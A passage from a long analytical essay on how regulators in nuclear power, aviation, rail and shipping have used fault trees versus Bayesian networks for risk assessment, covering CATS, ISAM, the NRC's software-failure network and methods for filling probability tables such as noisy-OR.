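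The NRC also has its own risk models, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, which Idaho National Laboratory maintains. They cover the operating US plants with event trees and fault trees built to common conventions. Staff use them to judge how serious an equipment failure or inspection finding was without depending on the plant owner's model. If the two models give different results, staff can investigate the specific difference. NRC inspectors also check that owners assess the risk of maintenance work using a suitable model that is kept up to date with the actual plant.

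### The diagram or the institutions?

WASH-1400 is strong evidence that fault trees alone do not make a study reviewable. Seven experts spent a year reviewing it and still could not follow many of its calculations. The expectations in the table would make sense for a study that used a different diagram, or none. The NRC's guide defines a probabilistic risk assessment by its accident scenarios, their frequencies and a set of technical elements, such as human error analysis, and the definition does not mention fault trees.

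Under the present system, NRC staff also no longer need to review the underlying model in depth if an owner follows the guide. They can concentrate on the key assumptions and on problems that the peer reviewers raised. Regulators can accept a large fault-tree model without reading it closely because qualified peer reviewers have already examined it in detail.

NASA also had fault trees, but it turned to qualitative methods after an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and it kept to them until after the Challenger accident in 1986. Being able to read a fault tree evidently did not persuade the agency to rely on the probability calculated for its top event.

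The diagram may still have made the institutions easier to build. An AND gate means the same thing at every plant, so a rule about gates applies to any tree, whether it describes pumps or power supplies. Every tree also yields minimal cut sets, which give reviewers a common form for comparing plants. The guide assumes this common form in places, such as where it covers how many unlikely cut sets an analyst may discard.

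The Lewis review also supports this argument. Despite their complaints, Lewis and colleagues praised WASH-1400 for working out the structure of many accident sequences, and recommended using the method for that purpose even where data were too poor to estimate probabilities. Reviewers could apparently understand the structure before there was a handbook or a standard. They might have learned less from a Bayesian network diagram, because its arrows do not show how causes combine.

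A regulator could apply the same rules on sources, assumptions and independent reviewers to a Bayesian network almost unchanged. It would need new rules for the diagram itself, such as how to define each variable's states and when a missing arrow needs justification. The nuclear record cannot show how much harder that would be, because the NRC developed its handbook, standards and peer reviews around fault trees.

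The NRC is now considering a wider range of methods. In August 2026 it asked for comments on *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications* (2026), its draft guidance for staff who review probabilistic risk assessments and alternatives to them. ANS's *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations* (2026), a set of slides on such alternatives, lists techniques from an international standard, including event trees, fault trees and Bayesian analysis, which is a broader category than Bayesian networks.

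## The Dutch air transport safety model and what aviation authorities kept of it

Aviation allows a more direct comparison of the two methods than nuclear power does. Between 2005 and 2008 a Dutch-led consortium described the causes of airline accidents in event sequence diagrams and fault trees. It then converted all the diagrams and trees into a single Bayesian network, the Causal Model for Air Transport Safety (CATS). Later projects in the United States and Europe chose to reuse the diagrams and trees but not the network.

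### From a crash in Amsterdam to an act of parliament

In October 1992 a Boeing 747 freighter crashed into an apartment complex in Amsterdam. Traffic at the city's Schiphol Airport was growing quickly and the airport planned a new runway, so the crash intensified an existing debate about the danger to people living nearby. Dutch law came to restrict building around airports according to the calculated risk of a crash. According to the Netherlands Ministry of Transport's *Causal Model for Air Transport Safety* (2009), the calculation used generic accident probabilities and ignored the causes of accidents, so it was almost no help in choosing measures to make flying safer.

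In 2001 parliament amended the Aviation Act to require the ministry to develop a causal model, meaning one that includes those causes. Parliament wanted the model to show that more flights would not increase the potential for disaster. Early results showed that a model of aviation alone could not do this, because the number of people at risk on the ground also depends on how many live near the airport. The strict demand for proof was removed from the law in 2003, which took the model out of a sometimes heated political debate. Another amendment in 2004 directed the work towards the safety of flying itself.

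The early work produced two demonstration models in 2001 and 2002 and did not commit the ministry to either type. The risk consultancy DNV built one with fault trees and event trees, and a group led by NLR, the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, built the other as a Bayesian network. Both organisations then joined the CATS consortium under Delft University of Technology. The ministry wanted to compare risks between airports and over time, choose between safety measures and inform the public. It also intended to use CATS to support risk-based safety oversight.

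### Why the builders wanted more than gates

NLR built its demonstration model for the Dutch and US aviation authorities. In *Aviation causal model using Bayesian Belief Nets to quantify management influence*, Roelen, Wever and colleagues (2003) argue that human behaviour is very hard to capture in AND and OR gates when a model covers a whole system. A crew's training, for example, makes mistakes more or less likely rather than simply working or failing.

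They illustrate this with missed approaches, which are landings that a crew abandons because conditions have become unsafe. In the base case, conditions call for a missed approach on 1.59% of flights, crews carry one out on 1.57%, and an aircraft hits the ground about once in 4 million flights. If crews no longer trained for missed approaches, they would carry one out on only 1.14% of flights, and a collision would happen about once in 170,000 flights. The size of that effect came from expert judgement. (The diagram for this case has a slip that any reader could find. It still gives 98.4% for "no missed approach", so two figures that should add up to 100% add up to 99.5%.)

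Roelen and colleagues acknowledged several drawbacks of Bayesian networks. Members of a team may understand "influence" differently, the number of probabilities can grow rapidly, and careless documentation can make judgements untraceable. They also warned about variables missing from the diagram. Suppose two-thirds of aircraft are heavy and the rest are light. The wind is too strong on 3% of approaches by light aircraft but never for heavy ones, and fuel problems affect 3% of approaches by heavy aircraft but none by light ones. Overall, the wind is too strong on 1% of approaches and fuel is a problem on 2%. (The paper swaps these two figures, which does not affect the result.) A network without a variable for aircraft type would multiply the two overall rates and give a 0.02% chance of both problems on the same approach. The true chance is zero because the two problems never affect the same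 type of aircraft.

A power cut that stops two cooling pumps fits easily into a fault tree. The CATS consortium concluded that fault trees cannot "readily" capture influences such as poor training or a weak safety culture, which do not stop anything directly but raise the probability of many failures at once. The tree for the two safeguards did include a partial influence, but hours of training and a score on a sleepiness scale would be much more cumbersome to add.

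The Netherlands Ministry of Transport report illustrates what a network adds with a small example of a system that can fail in two ways, each requiring an equipment failure and an operator who fails to recover from it. Training and fatigue affect both operators. If the operators have 150 hours of training over three years, the average probability of human error falls from 0.0090 to 0.0040, and that of system failure from 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.8 × 10⁻⁴.

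When the consortium also removed the influence of training and fatigue, the 95th percentile of the system's failure probability, a pessimistic estimate, fell only from 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.4 × 10⁻⁴. In this case the network made little difference to the estimate of risk. It was useful because analysts could use it to assess the effect of training, which they could not do with a tree containing only the two operator errors.

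### Turning the trees into one network

CATS covers 33 kinds of accident, each with its own event sequence diagram. One diagram starts with a pilot losing track of the aircraft's position and motion, which happens on about 8.4 of every 100 million flights. The crew then fails to keep control in 38% of cases, so this kind of accident happens on about 3.2 of every 100 million flights. Fault trees give the causes of each step. The model includes more than 100 points where somebody has to act to prevent an accident. For these, the consortium built three models of human error, covering flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance technicians.

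The combined network has about 1,400 variables and 5,000 arrows, and leaves out nearly a million possible arrows. The consortium had to extract or estimate a few thousand numbers for it.

Large probability tables were less of a problem because CATS mostly avoided them. Lin, a member of the CATS team, describes the alternative in *Safety Management and Risk Modelling in Aviation* (2011). Each variable has a probability distribution over a range of values, and each arrow that represents an uncertain influence has a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how strongly two variables rise and fall together. By Lin's count, a variable with five states and six yes/no parents would need a table of 320 entries. With this method, it needs six correlations and its own distribution.

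This gives a reviewer far fewer numbers to check, but each is harder to relate to experience. In the training example, the correlation between training and human error is −0.7. An operations manager may be able to say whether well-trained crews make half as many mistakes, but probably not whether −0.7 is more accurate than −0.5.

The names of the variables can also mislead. The team needed measurable quantities, so "weather" in the flight crew model is the rainfall rate, and "intra-cockpit communication" depends on how often the two pilots have different mother tongues. A reader could easily assume that "communication" covers much more than language. Fault trees can have misleading labels too, but the problem is greater for influences such as communication, which have no obvious unit. The team dropped two of the nine factors it first selected, pilot attitude and procedures, because they were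 too complicated to express as numbers.

### What users asked for and what they got

The consortium interviewed possible users in two rounds, with seven interviews in the first and nine in the second. All the interviewees already knew the modelling approach and belonged to the project's expert or advisory groups, whose members came from airlines, air traffic control, regulators and universities, among others.

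In the first round, the interviewees said that the unclear goal of CATS was hampering its development. They wanted reliable and understandable results, and said the model "should not be a black box". In the second round, when asked how to make the model transparent, they said that transparency means different things to different groups. Users needed results in operational terms that suited their work, while specialists needed full access to the details to review them.

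These requirements were for a model still under construction, so they show that informed users worried about opacity, but not that anyone found the finished network opaque. The consortium later compared what it had delivered with 44 wishes from users and the ministry.

| Wish | Result at the end of the project |
|---|---|
| A transparent model | Extensive documentation, and a database with the source of each number |
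| A scientifically valid model | Published papers, but validation remained unfinished |
| A model useful to all potential users | Pilot sessions and discussions, until the client stopped paying for more discussions |
| A link between the model and regulations | Started but unfinished |
| The risks related to safety oversight | Available only if somebody first estimates how oversight changes the probability of failure |
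| Support for communication with the public | "No, models do not do this", though the results may help |

The database is the strongest answer to the complaint that networks hide their assumptions. It records the source of each number, and colours in the diagrams and fault trees show the type of evidence. Green marks numbers taken directly from records of events and flights, blue those based on the mix of causes in past accidents, white those the team deduced from other numbers, and yellow those based on expert judgement. Reviewers can therefore spot expert judgements at a glance, which most fault trees do not allow.

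However, the conversion into a network made some numbers harder to compare with their sources, because accident records already reflect any dependence between events and the network represented that dependence separately. The consortium adjusted the model so that the total frequency of accidents still matched history, and tried to confine large percentage errors to outcomes that contribute little to the total. It needed to repeat this adjustment after adding the influence of management, but the project ended before it could.

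Validation was incomplete because the consortium had used all the available data to build and calibrate the model, leaving none for an independent test. It postponed case studies and comparisons with other models to a later project. It also acknowledged that differences of a factor of 1.5 at each layer of a model compound to a factor of 11 over six layers. Drawing the model as a fault tree would not have solved either problem.

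The client's instruction to spend no more on user discussions may have affected transparency more than the type of diagram did. Interviewees in the second round had recommended a series of sessions in which users would try the model and comment on it. The consortium held pilot sessions but stopped further discussions with users outside them. Only users could have said whether the results made operational sense, and the consortium lost much of its opportunity to ask them.

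### The FAA's hybrid model and its successor in fault trees

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had helped to pay for NLR's 2003 network. *Development and Validation of a Comprehensive Hybrid Causal Model for Safety Assessment* (Roelen, Wever and colleagues, 2008) describes the next model, which had 31 event sequence diagrams in its top layer, fault trees below them, and Bayesian networks that extended the chain of causes to human and organisational factors. The model was for an FAA programme on safety oversight, and the agency's analysts and principal inspectors helped review and validate it. FAA staff were therefore willing to work on a model with a Bayesian layer, though their participation does not mean that they approved of it or later relied on it.

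A different FAA programme produced the Integrated Safety Assessment Model (ISAM), the aviation model with 35 event sequence diagrams and 4,552 nodes described earlier. A working group began work on it in January 2013 by reviewing the CATS diagrams and trees alongside a European model of air traffic management. According to Dillon-Merrill and colleagues, the group adopted 30 of the Dutch scenarios and added five, including landings on the wrong runway and take-offs from a taxiway. The European work had drawn on past accidents, and the FAA also wanted to cover accidents that could happen but had not.

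Experts reviewed ISAM in ten meetings, mostly by teleconference. They tried to fit past accidents into the diagrams and looked for contributing factors missing from the trees. The group revised the trees during the reviews so that the experts could see whether the group had understood their comments. The experts mostly asked for additions, so the trees grew steadily more complex, and the group came to see a lasting trade-off between simplicity and completeness.

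The meetings tested only the structure of the model, because the group had not yet assigned probabilities to the nodes. Experts might also have found as many omissions in a network if someone had taken them through it one accident at a time.

A small tree for "incorrect flight crew actions" appears 167 times across ISAM's 35 diagrams, with causes such as inadequate procedures and poor teamwork. An airline with bad procedures is likely to have problems in many of those places at once. CATS used its network to represent influences of this kind. The group left dependence for later, so the trees in ISAM had no links between the copies.

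This gap matters less when analysts take the probability of a branch directly from accident records. The probability then already reflects whatever dependence existed in those accidents, so the estimate of current risk may be reasonable. The gap is more serious when the FAA wants to know how a new procedure would affect many kinds of accident together, and assessing such changes was one of the model's purposes.

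### ASCOS and the return to simple rules

The EU project ASCOS (Aviation Safety and Certification of new Operations and Systems) made a similar choice when it needed a risk model to help certify new aircraft systems and procedures. In *Risk models and accident scenarios*, Roelen, Verstraeten and colleagues (2013) started from the CATS diagrams and trees and reduced them to 29 scenarios by renaming, redefining, merging and removing parts. They adjusted the trees to the level of detail they needed, which was limited because aviation often lacks data on less critical failures. The FAA's reviewers had pushed for more detail. Roelen and colleagues revised the report in response to comments from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

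The lead author, Alfred Roelen of NLR, had also led the 2003 paper on the drawbacks of gates and had worked on CATS. In a later ASCOS paper, *Risk models and accident scenarios in the total aviation system*, Roelen, Verstraeten and colleagues (2014) describe the great advantage of event sequence diagrams and fault trees as "a very simple set of rules and symbols" for analysing very complex systems.

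The paper uses a fire on board to show how such a model can accommodate future risks. New high-energy electrical systems could make fires more likely, so the paper links them to two basic events for ignition. A decline in the number of pilots with military training could leave crews knowing less about aircraft systems, so the paper links this decline to the events in which the crew fails to use the fire extinguishing system correctly. An analyst can then monitor warning signs, such as electrical faults, and update the probability of an accident. This works well because each new hazard has an identifiable place in the tree.

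According to the paper, a weakness in safety culture can contribute to several events in the trees, probably to a different degree in each. Surveys of safety culture are also better at comparing organisations or following trends than at producing probabilities. The paper uses what it calls a stopgap, in which experts estimate a factor for each affected event and the analyst multiplies the event's probability by that factor. ISAM used a similar method and collected the experts' estimates through a website.

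Such factors can account for some of the dependence that a network models. In the example of the two safeguards, suppose the shared condition C is now a poor safety culture, which 10% of organisations have and which raises the failure probability of each safeguard from 0.05 to 0.55. An analyst who assesses one organisation at a time can apply the right factor to both safeguards, and will get a probability of 0.3025 that both fail if the culture is poor, or 0.0025 if it is good. The average over all organisations is 0.0325, the same as in the network. But an analyst who multiplies the average failure probabilities will get 0.01 again. The method is therefore sound for an organisation whose culture is known, but can badly underestimate the risk for a whole industry.

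The factors are easier to explain than correlations, but they are still expert judgements and need provenance records just as much.

### Dependence in a later FAA method

The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) also mentions the FAA's hybrid model. The FAA uses the methodology under evaluation, TARAM, to estimate the risk from a safety problem in airliners already in service. TARAM follows a chain of events from the problem to a possible accident, and the FAA often relies on engineering judgement for the probabilities because it lacks data.

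The National Academies committee wanted TARAM to build on the fault trees that manufacturers prepare when they certify an aircraft. Where data on component failures are lacking, the committee considered it an option to also model the underlying causes. Its two examples were the software from the hybrid model, which adds a Bayesian network beneath the diagrams and trees, and a method from nuclear power that simulates the physical process of failure. The committee did not object that the network was opaque, but it did not recommend that the FAA adopt it either.

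The committee was more concerned that TARAM had no model for calculating how likely components or subsystems are to fail together. FAA staff instead ask whether one foreseeable common cause could lead to a catastrophe. If so, they can classify the aircraft's condition as unsafe whatever the calculated risk. The committee recommended that the FAA evaluate, within six months, whether to use the quantitative methods for common causes found in other industries. In those methods, analysts connect event trees to fault trees and then include the probabilities of components in the same minimal cut set failing together. The committee therefore looked mainly to fault trees to handle dependence between components, which advocates of Bayesian networks often present as a weak point of fault trees.

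The committee also found that TARAM had no proper way to assess the reliability of flight, cabin and maintenance crews. It discussed established methods of human reliability analysis for this purpose, many from the nuclear industry. Human behaviour had been the main reason for building the Dutch network two decades earlier.

### Was the network too hard to read?

The documents do not establish that authorities prefer fault trees because they can read them, though the history of CATS seems to support this view. Dillon-Merrill and colleagues describe how the FAA's working group adapted the European models, but do not explain why it left out the network. The ASCOS researchers do not explain why they left it out either when they describe the development of their own model. They praise the simplicity of trees, but do not give it as a reason.

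Roelen and colleagues do explain why ASCOS did not use Lin's related proposal for connecting safety management to the fault trees. They considered it a theoretical solution, but wrote that its description of safety management did not fit well with that of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards. This objection concerns the model's categories and would also have applied to a fault tree with the same categories.

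Lin comments most directly on readability, writing that converting the diagrams and trees into a single network "makes the model less transparent" and the mathematics highly complex. Citing earlier work by Roelen, Lin recommends the approach only for problems that really need it. This judgement carries some weight because Lin worked on CATS and had no obvious reason to play down its strengths. But it is a builder's opinion, not the result of a test with users, and Lin does not explain what users could no longer see.

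It is also unclear how far the Netherlands Ministry of Transport relied on CATS. Its 2009 report describes an intention to use the model in safety oversight, but no decision based on it. A 2013 ASCOS publication describes CATS as having been "used and studied" for a couple of years, but does not specify who had used it or for what. The consortium had expected slow progress. Dutch researchers had proposed a similar model for chemical plants in 1984, and it took about 20 years to become part of Dutch law.

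## Bayesian networks before nuclear, rail, maritime and offshore regulators

Aviation authorities left little record of why they kept the Dutch diagrams and trees but not the network. The NRC's records are more useful because the agency paid for a Bayesian network to estimate how often safety software fails, and its advisers questioned the researchers in public during the work. The advisers objected mainly to the evidence behind the numbers.

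Software is hard to represent in any risk model. Pumps wear out, and the records of similar pumps give a failure rate, whereas software fails when it meets conditions that trigger a defect already in it. A reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when it moves outside safe limits, seldom has to act, so there is little experience from which to estimate how often its software meets such conditions.

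### Writing down an assessor's judgement

In the 1990s European researchers proposed Bayesian networks as a way to let others check an assessor's reasoning. *Formalising a Software Safety Case via Belief Networks* (Delic, Mazzanti and Strigini, 1995) describes an assessor who uses "engineering judgement" to combine evidence about design methods, quality assurance and testing, none of it sufficient alone. The paper cites Richard Feynman's view that "engineering judgement" means people are "just going to make up numbers". With a network, the assessor would have to write the reasoning down, and other assessors and licensing authorities could inspect it. They would need to check only the premises, because software would check the calculation.

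This was a prediction about what authorities would find useful, and no authority had tested it. The examples used plausible numbers rather than data from real projects. Delic and colleagues warned that a formal argument cannot make up for missing knowledge.

*Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, 1997) presents a network that represents the judgement of an independent assessor who advises a safety authority on whether to license a computer system for a nuclear plant. One co-author, P.-J. Courtois, worked for the Belgian inspection body AV Nuclear. The network covers only the first stage of development and leads to one variable, the adequacy of the computer system specification, which assigns safety functions to hardware and software.

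The network has 28 variables in three clusters, for the quality of the requirements, the design process and the specification itself. The assessor would normally enter values for 15 of them, such as the designers' reputation and the commercial pressure on the manufacturer. Software would then calculate probabilities for the rest.

An independent assessor supplied the numbers. For most variables, the assessor started from how often each outcome had occurred in earlier safety cases, then adjusted for the small sample. The assessor kept the plants, manufacturers and systems in those cases confidential, even from the co-authors. A reviewer could therefore read every number in the tables but could not trace many of them to their evidence.

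The team could not at first complete the probability table for the performance of the design process. That performance has three grades and five parents, whose states combine in 108 ways, so the table needs 324 entries, of which 216 are free. Adding a variable between this variable and its parents would have made the table smaller, but the assessor preferred to keep the existing structure. The team published sample results with the table unfinished, by fixing four of the five parents at assumed values. The results below are the probabilities, in per cent, of each grade of specification.

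| How the manufacturer's checks look | Awful | Unsatisfactory | OK | Good | Wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 7.1 | 28.6 | 50.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Unsatisfactory | 4.4 | 57.1 | 33.8 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Good | 7.3 | 17.9 | 57.5 | 16.0 | 1.3 |

The two lowest specification grades both indicate safety problems. As one would expect, their combined probability rises from 36% to 61% if the checks look unsatisfactory and falls to 25% if they look good. But the probability of the worst grade, "awful", falls if the checks look unsatisfactory and rises slightly if they look good.

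Fenton and colleagues do not comment on this. It may be intentional, because a manufacturer might find it easier to check a document whose problems are obvious ("awful") than one whose problems are hard to pin down ("unsatisfactory"). It may also be a mistake in one of the tables. A reviewer could not tell from the diagram alone and would need the tables and the assessor's reasons for them.

The team later completed the large table and had a working network. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues report in *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (1998) that the exercise raised "difficult questions" about large tables in general. Courtois's involvement shows that someone at an inspection body thought the method worth exploring, but not that the Belgian authorities accepted it.

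The Finnish nuclear regulator STUK published Helminen's *Bayes-verkkojen soveltaminen turvallisuuskriittisten ohjelmoitavien automaatiojärjestelmien luotettavuuden arviointiin* (2001), a study of Bayesian networks for estimating the reliability of safety-critical programmable systems. Here too, publication does not by itself show that the regulator accepts results from the method.

### The NRC's network for software failures

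The NRC's *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model for Quantifying the Probability of Software Failure*, published in January 2018, describes a network meant to estimate the probability that software in a protection system fails when the plant needs it. Brookhaven National Laboratory led the work with Korean partners.

The network models software through five phases: requirements, design, coding, testing and installation. In each phase, the quality of development affects how many defects the developers introduce, and the quality of checking affects how many they find. Any that remain pass to the next phase.

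Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program's size is 100 function points and that the developers introduce 0.2 defects per point during design, or 20 in total. If checking finds 80% of them, 4 remain. If another 10 defects came from the requirements phase and checking finds half of those, 5 remain, so 9 defects pass to the coding phase.

The last step converts the number of remaining defects into a probability of failure. For simplicity, the researchers assumed that the two are proportional, so software with 18 defects would fail twice as often as software with 9. The network can supply this ratio, but a baseline failure probability has to come from elsewhere. In 2014 Tsong-Lun Chu of Brookhaven suggested assuming that software meets a goal, such as one failure in 100,000 demands, and working backwards. A model calibrated this way could compare two programs but could not test whether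 either meets the goal, because the goal is already an input. For the baseline, the 2018 report draws on operating experience with protection-system software.

The other numbers came mostly from three rounds of expert elicitation. In the first round, experts in software development reviewed the structure. In the second, experts with nuclear experience supplied numbers for the tables. In the third, people who knew two trial systems scored the quality of the developers' work. One system controls a test loop at a research reactor in Idaho, and the other is a prototype Korean protection system. The researchers then updated some of the experts' figures with published data and the few development records they had.

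They obtained failure probabilities for both systems and considered the method feasible. But they wrote that using the results to support regulatory decisions "is inappropriate", because they knew too little about the two systems and had too little data. They also listed general limits of Bayesian networks, including independence assumptions that are hard to verify and tables that become very complex as parents are added, but did not give these as reasons for keeping the results out of regulation.

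The report has no legal force. According to its opening pages, binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders, and contractors' views are not necessarily the NRC's. In the terms used earlier, the NRC sponsored the network but did not rely on it or require it.

A fault tree would not have done much better. According to the report, the NRC licenses digital systems by "deterministic engineering criteria", which are rules about the design rather than a calculated probability. There was also no agreed method for including digital systems in a plant's risk assessment. Some researchers had proposed fault trees, but nobody had yet shown that these adequately captured the dependencies in digital systems.

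### What the NRC's advisers objected to

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is a panel of experts that reviews the NRC's safety work. Chu presented the network to one of its subcommittees in November 2014, when only the first round of elicitation was complete. According to the NRC's *Minutes of the ACRS DI&C Subcommittee Meeting* (2015), the members "expressed skepticism about this approach" because the researchers needed to account carefully for bias among the experts and because converting a defect density into a failure rate was difficult.

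According to the transcript, Joy Rempe asked whether a vendor who scored the quality of its own software would have a conflict of interest. Chu agreed that this was possible and suggested adding an NRC reviewer who knew the project. Chu also doubted that the first panel had found time to read all the tables of software development activities it received, which ran to 13 pages or more.

Dennis Bley pointed out that people had been counting software defects for 40 years, and that a defect might be in code that never runs. Dana Powers called converting defects to failures the "holy grail" of software reliability. John Stetkar, who chaired the meeting, compared the approach to predicting whether a valve will open from every decision made about its screws.

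These objections concern the inputs and the theory that connects defects to failures. An analyst who entered the same estimate in a fault tree as the probability of a "software fails" basic event would face all of them.

The members also seem to have understood the network well enough to criticise its structure. When Chu showed the overall diagram, Bley called it "just a straight path". Myron Hecht, a consultant to the committee, noticed that it had no variables for changing requirements, staff turnover or tight schedules. The researchers replied that late changes would show up in the scores for the quality of the work, for example under "traceability".

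Some people at the meeting showed signs of confusion. Charles Brown said "I vaguely understand" after an explanation of how a variable can have more than two states. Bley could not find a definition of "fault size distribution", the term for the link between defects and failures, in the report provided for the meeting. The staff had sent the members a report on a different method and nothing on the network. This documentation failure was much like those the Lewis group encountered in 1978.

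The clearest complaint about complexity came from Bev Littlewood, a network specialist who co-authored the 1997 model and advised the NRC project. By Chu's account, Littlewood was concerned about the model's complexity and had become "somewhat negative" about using networks for software. Littlewood had also written a paper in which a network gave a counter-intuitive result about tests without failures. Kevin Coyne of the NRC recalled Littlewood's view that the network would at best provide a "weak prior", meaning a vague starting estimate, so that the final result would depend mostly on later evidence. Both Chu's and Coyne's accounts are second-hand.

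Coyne also said the NRC found the network attractive because its staff, when licensing a digital system, already review how carefully the developer has worked, and a network might connect that review to the reliability of the software. Bley thought experience with Bayesian networks could be useful in other areas even if this project failed, for example in adding a network as a layer on top of a plant's risk assessment.

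The subcommittee expressed scepticism but did not issue a formal rejection. When the full committee discussed the research in July 2015, Bley reminded the staff that the ACRS "only speaks through our letters" (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Open Session*, 2015). The problem also extended well beyond Bayesian networks. At the same meeting, Ming Li of the NRC said that none of the more than 100 published models of software reliability met the needs of the NRC and its risk assessments.

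Coyne said access to information was a big challenge because details of software and its development are usually proprietary. The project had almost no way forward until the Idaho laboratory volunteered its system. The staff had also moved a second method, statistical testing, ahead of the Bayesian network because the testing was going well. Testers using this method run the software under thousands of simulated plant conditions and count the failures. In one of about 10,000 runs, the Idaho system failed to send a shutdown signal, but the failure did not recur in about 100 repeats of the same test.

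Coyne said it was too soon to tell when this work would lead to regulatory guidance. Research has continued since. Idaho National Laboratory's *Redundancy guided System theoretic Hazard* (2024) describes a method for new software that has no operating record. The method combines a Bayesian network with human reliability analysis and a model of common-cause failures. Liu, Ma and Lane's NRC-sponsored *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (2026) still found the reliability of digital control systems difficult to quantify, because operating experience is limited, failures are classified inconsistently, and conventional risk models represent links between hardware and software poorly.

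### Standards and rules in other industries

Outside nuclear power, the rules usually require a risk assessment but leave the method open. The 2019 edition of IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, describes Bayesian networks alongside fault trees and event trees. It is a guide to choosing a technique, so it supports the use of a network without requiring one. By contrast, the 2023 aviation practice ARP4761A sets out fault tree analysis in detail but has no equivalent treatment of Bayesian networks, so a manufacturer that preferred a network would have to explain its method more fully.

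In the United Kingdom, the offshore safety case regulations of 2015 require operators to show that they have evaluated the risks of major accidents, and the railway safety regulations of 2006 require a suitable and sufficient risk assessment. Neither set of regulations prescribes a type of diagram. The rail industry's national Safety Risk Model consists of fault trees and event trees. It was already established when Bearfield and Marsh built their derailment network as a research exercise.

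Shipping provides a stronger possible example of a regulator relying on a Bayesian network. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has guidelines for Formal Safety Assessment, a five-step procedure for comparing proposed rules by their effects on risk and cost. In 2006 Denmark and Norway submitted an assessment of electronic navigation charts that used a Bayesian network to estimate how much the charts would reduce groundings. In 2009 the IMO decided to make the charts compulsory on many ships. The network was part of the case for a binding rule, although this does not prove that it persuaded the delegates.

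A Bayesian network has a smaller role in IWRAP, a tool from the lighthouse and buoy organisation IALA for estimating collisions and groundings in a waterway. The tool first uses traffic data to calculate how many collisions would occur if nobody took action. It then multiplies this number by the probability that the crews fail to act in time, which users can estimate with a Bayesian network or take from accident records. For example, 500 potential collisions a year and a probability of 0.0001 would give 0.05 collisions a year, or one every 20 years.

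### Small networks inside conventional models

In the maritime examples and the NRC project, the network was applied to a limited problem, and its output went into a larger calculation that reviewers already understood. The NRC's researchers designed theirs this way because existing plant models consist of event trees and fault trees, so a software failure has to enter them as an event with a probability. The FAA's hybrid model also placed its networks beneath diagrams and trees. This pattern appears among uses that regulators have sponsored or considered; there are too few clear cases of regulators relying on a network to establish a pattern among those.

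The arrangement lets a reviewer who distrusts the network see how much its estimate affects the result. Suppose a protection system fails if either its hardware or its software fails, and the hardware fails once in 10,000 demands. If the network's estimate for the software is one failure in a million demands, a tenfold underestimate raises the total by about 9%. If the estimate is one in 1,000, software failures dominate the total, and the reviewer has good reason to examine the network closely.

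Keeping the diagram small is less of a safeguard. The 1997 network had only 28 variables, and a single table still held it up.

Analysts can also omit a dependence when they enter a Bayesian network's result into a fault tree. Suppose a plant has two redundant protection channels running the same program, and the network gives the program a failure probability of one in 10,000. If the analyst enters this as a separate basic event for each channel and multiplies, the probability that software disables both is one in 100 million. But the same defect, under the same plant conditions, could disable both channels at once, so the true probability could be close to one in 10,000. The network may be correct and the tree easy to read despite this error, so a reviewer has to check whether the two software events should be a single event.

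## Filling in probability tables so that a reviewer can check them

The table that held up the 1997 nuclear network needed 216 numbers from one assessor. Analysts can ask experts for every number, which gives a reviewer a long list of judgements to check, or ask for a few and calculate the rest with a formula, which shortens the list but adds assumptions. Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang (2014), in *Quantification of Bayesian Belief Net Relationships for HRA from Operational Event Analyses*, argue that the transparency of this step matters for the acceptability of Bayesian networks, especially when most of the numbers come from experts.

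### Asking for every row

With direct entry, an expert gives a probability for each row of the table. Rohmer's review, *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks* (2020), describes several aids. Experts can mark a scale that has both words and numbers, adjust the coloured part of a wheel, or compare bets. Rohmer reports that the scale is preferred because it is simple and gives more consistent answers. Critics find the wheel unsuitable for very small probabilities, which are common in safety work, and find comparing bets too slow.

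If the expert enters each probability directly instead of using a formula, the reviewer can see every number the expert gave. Software can compare rows that differ by one adverse condition and flag any pair in which the extra condition makes failure less likely. A table with five yes/no parents has 80 such pairs.

In *Bayesian Belief Networks and Human Error Quantification*, Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang (2015) reviewed 26 studies that used Bayesian networks for human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make mistakes. They found that experts had mostly filled in the probability tables row by row, and thought this could make the numbers difficult to trace.

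If an analyst has an expert's opinion and a few records, the analyst can express the opinion as imaginary observations and add them to the real ones. Suppose an expert expects 2 failures in 20 attempts, and a test produces 5 failures in 20. The combined estimate is 7/40, or 17.5%. A reviewer can see how much of the estimate comes from opinion and recalculate it with less weight on the expert.

### Noisy-OR

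Noisy-OR is the best-known formula for yes/no variables. It assumes that each cause has its own separate chance of producing the effect:

P(Y = 1 | x) = 1 − (1 − l₀) × (1 − l₁)^x₁ × … × (1 − lₙ)^xₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if cause i is present and 0 if it is absent, and lᵢ is the probability that cause i is enough to produce the effect by itself. The leak, l₀, covers causes that the model leaves out. The effect is absent only if the leak and every cause present fail to produce it, so the formula multiplies their probabilities of failing and subtracts the product from 1. A table for an effect with five parents then needs six numbers instead of 32.

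The second fault tree for the two safeguards used the same formula with one cause, a leak of 0.05 and an l₁ of 0.526, which gave 0.55. A noisy-OR table is therefore an OR gate whose causes trigger the output only some of the time, and a reviewer who knows fault trees can read it that way.

The reviewer also needs the exact question. "How likely is failure if the attacker uses an unfamiliar technique and no other listed cause is present?" has the answer 0.55, because unlisted causes may still be at work. If the question also rules out unlisted causes, the answer is 0.526. An analyst who enters the first answer as l₁ counts the leak twice and gets 0.57. That error is small, but with a leak of 0.3 and an answer of 0.5 the row would come out at 0.65. (The formula itself is easy to get wrong. Rohmer prints it as the probability that the effect does not occur, which would turn every row upside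 down.)

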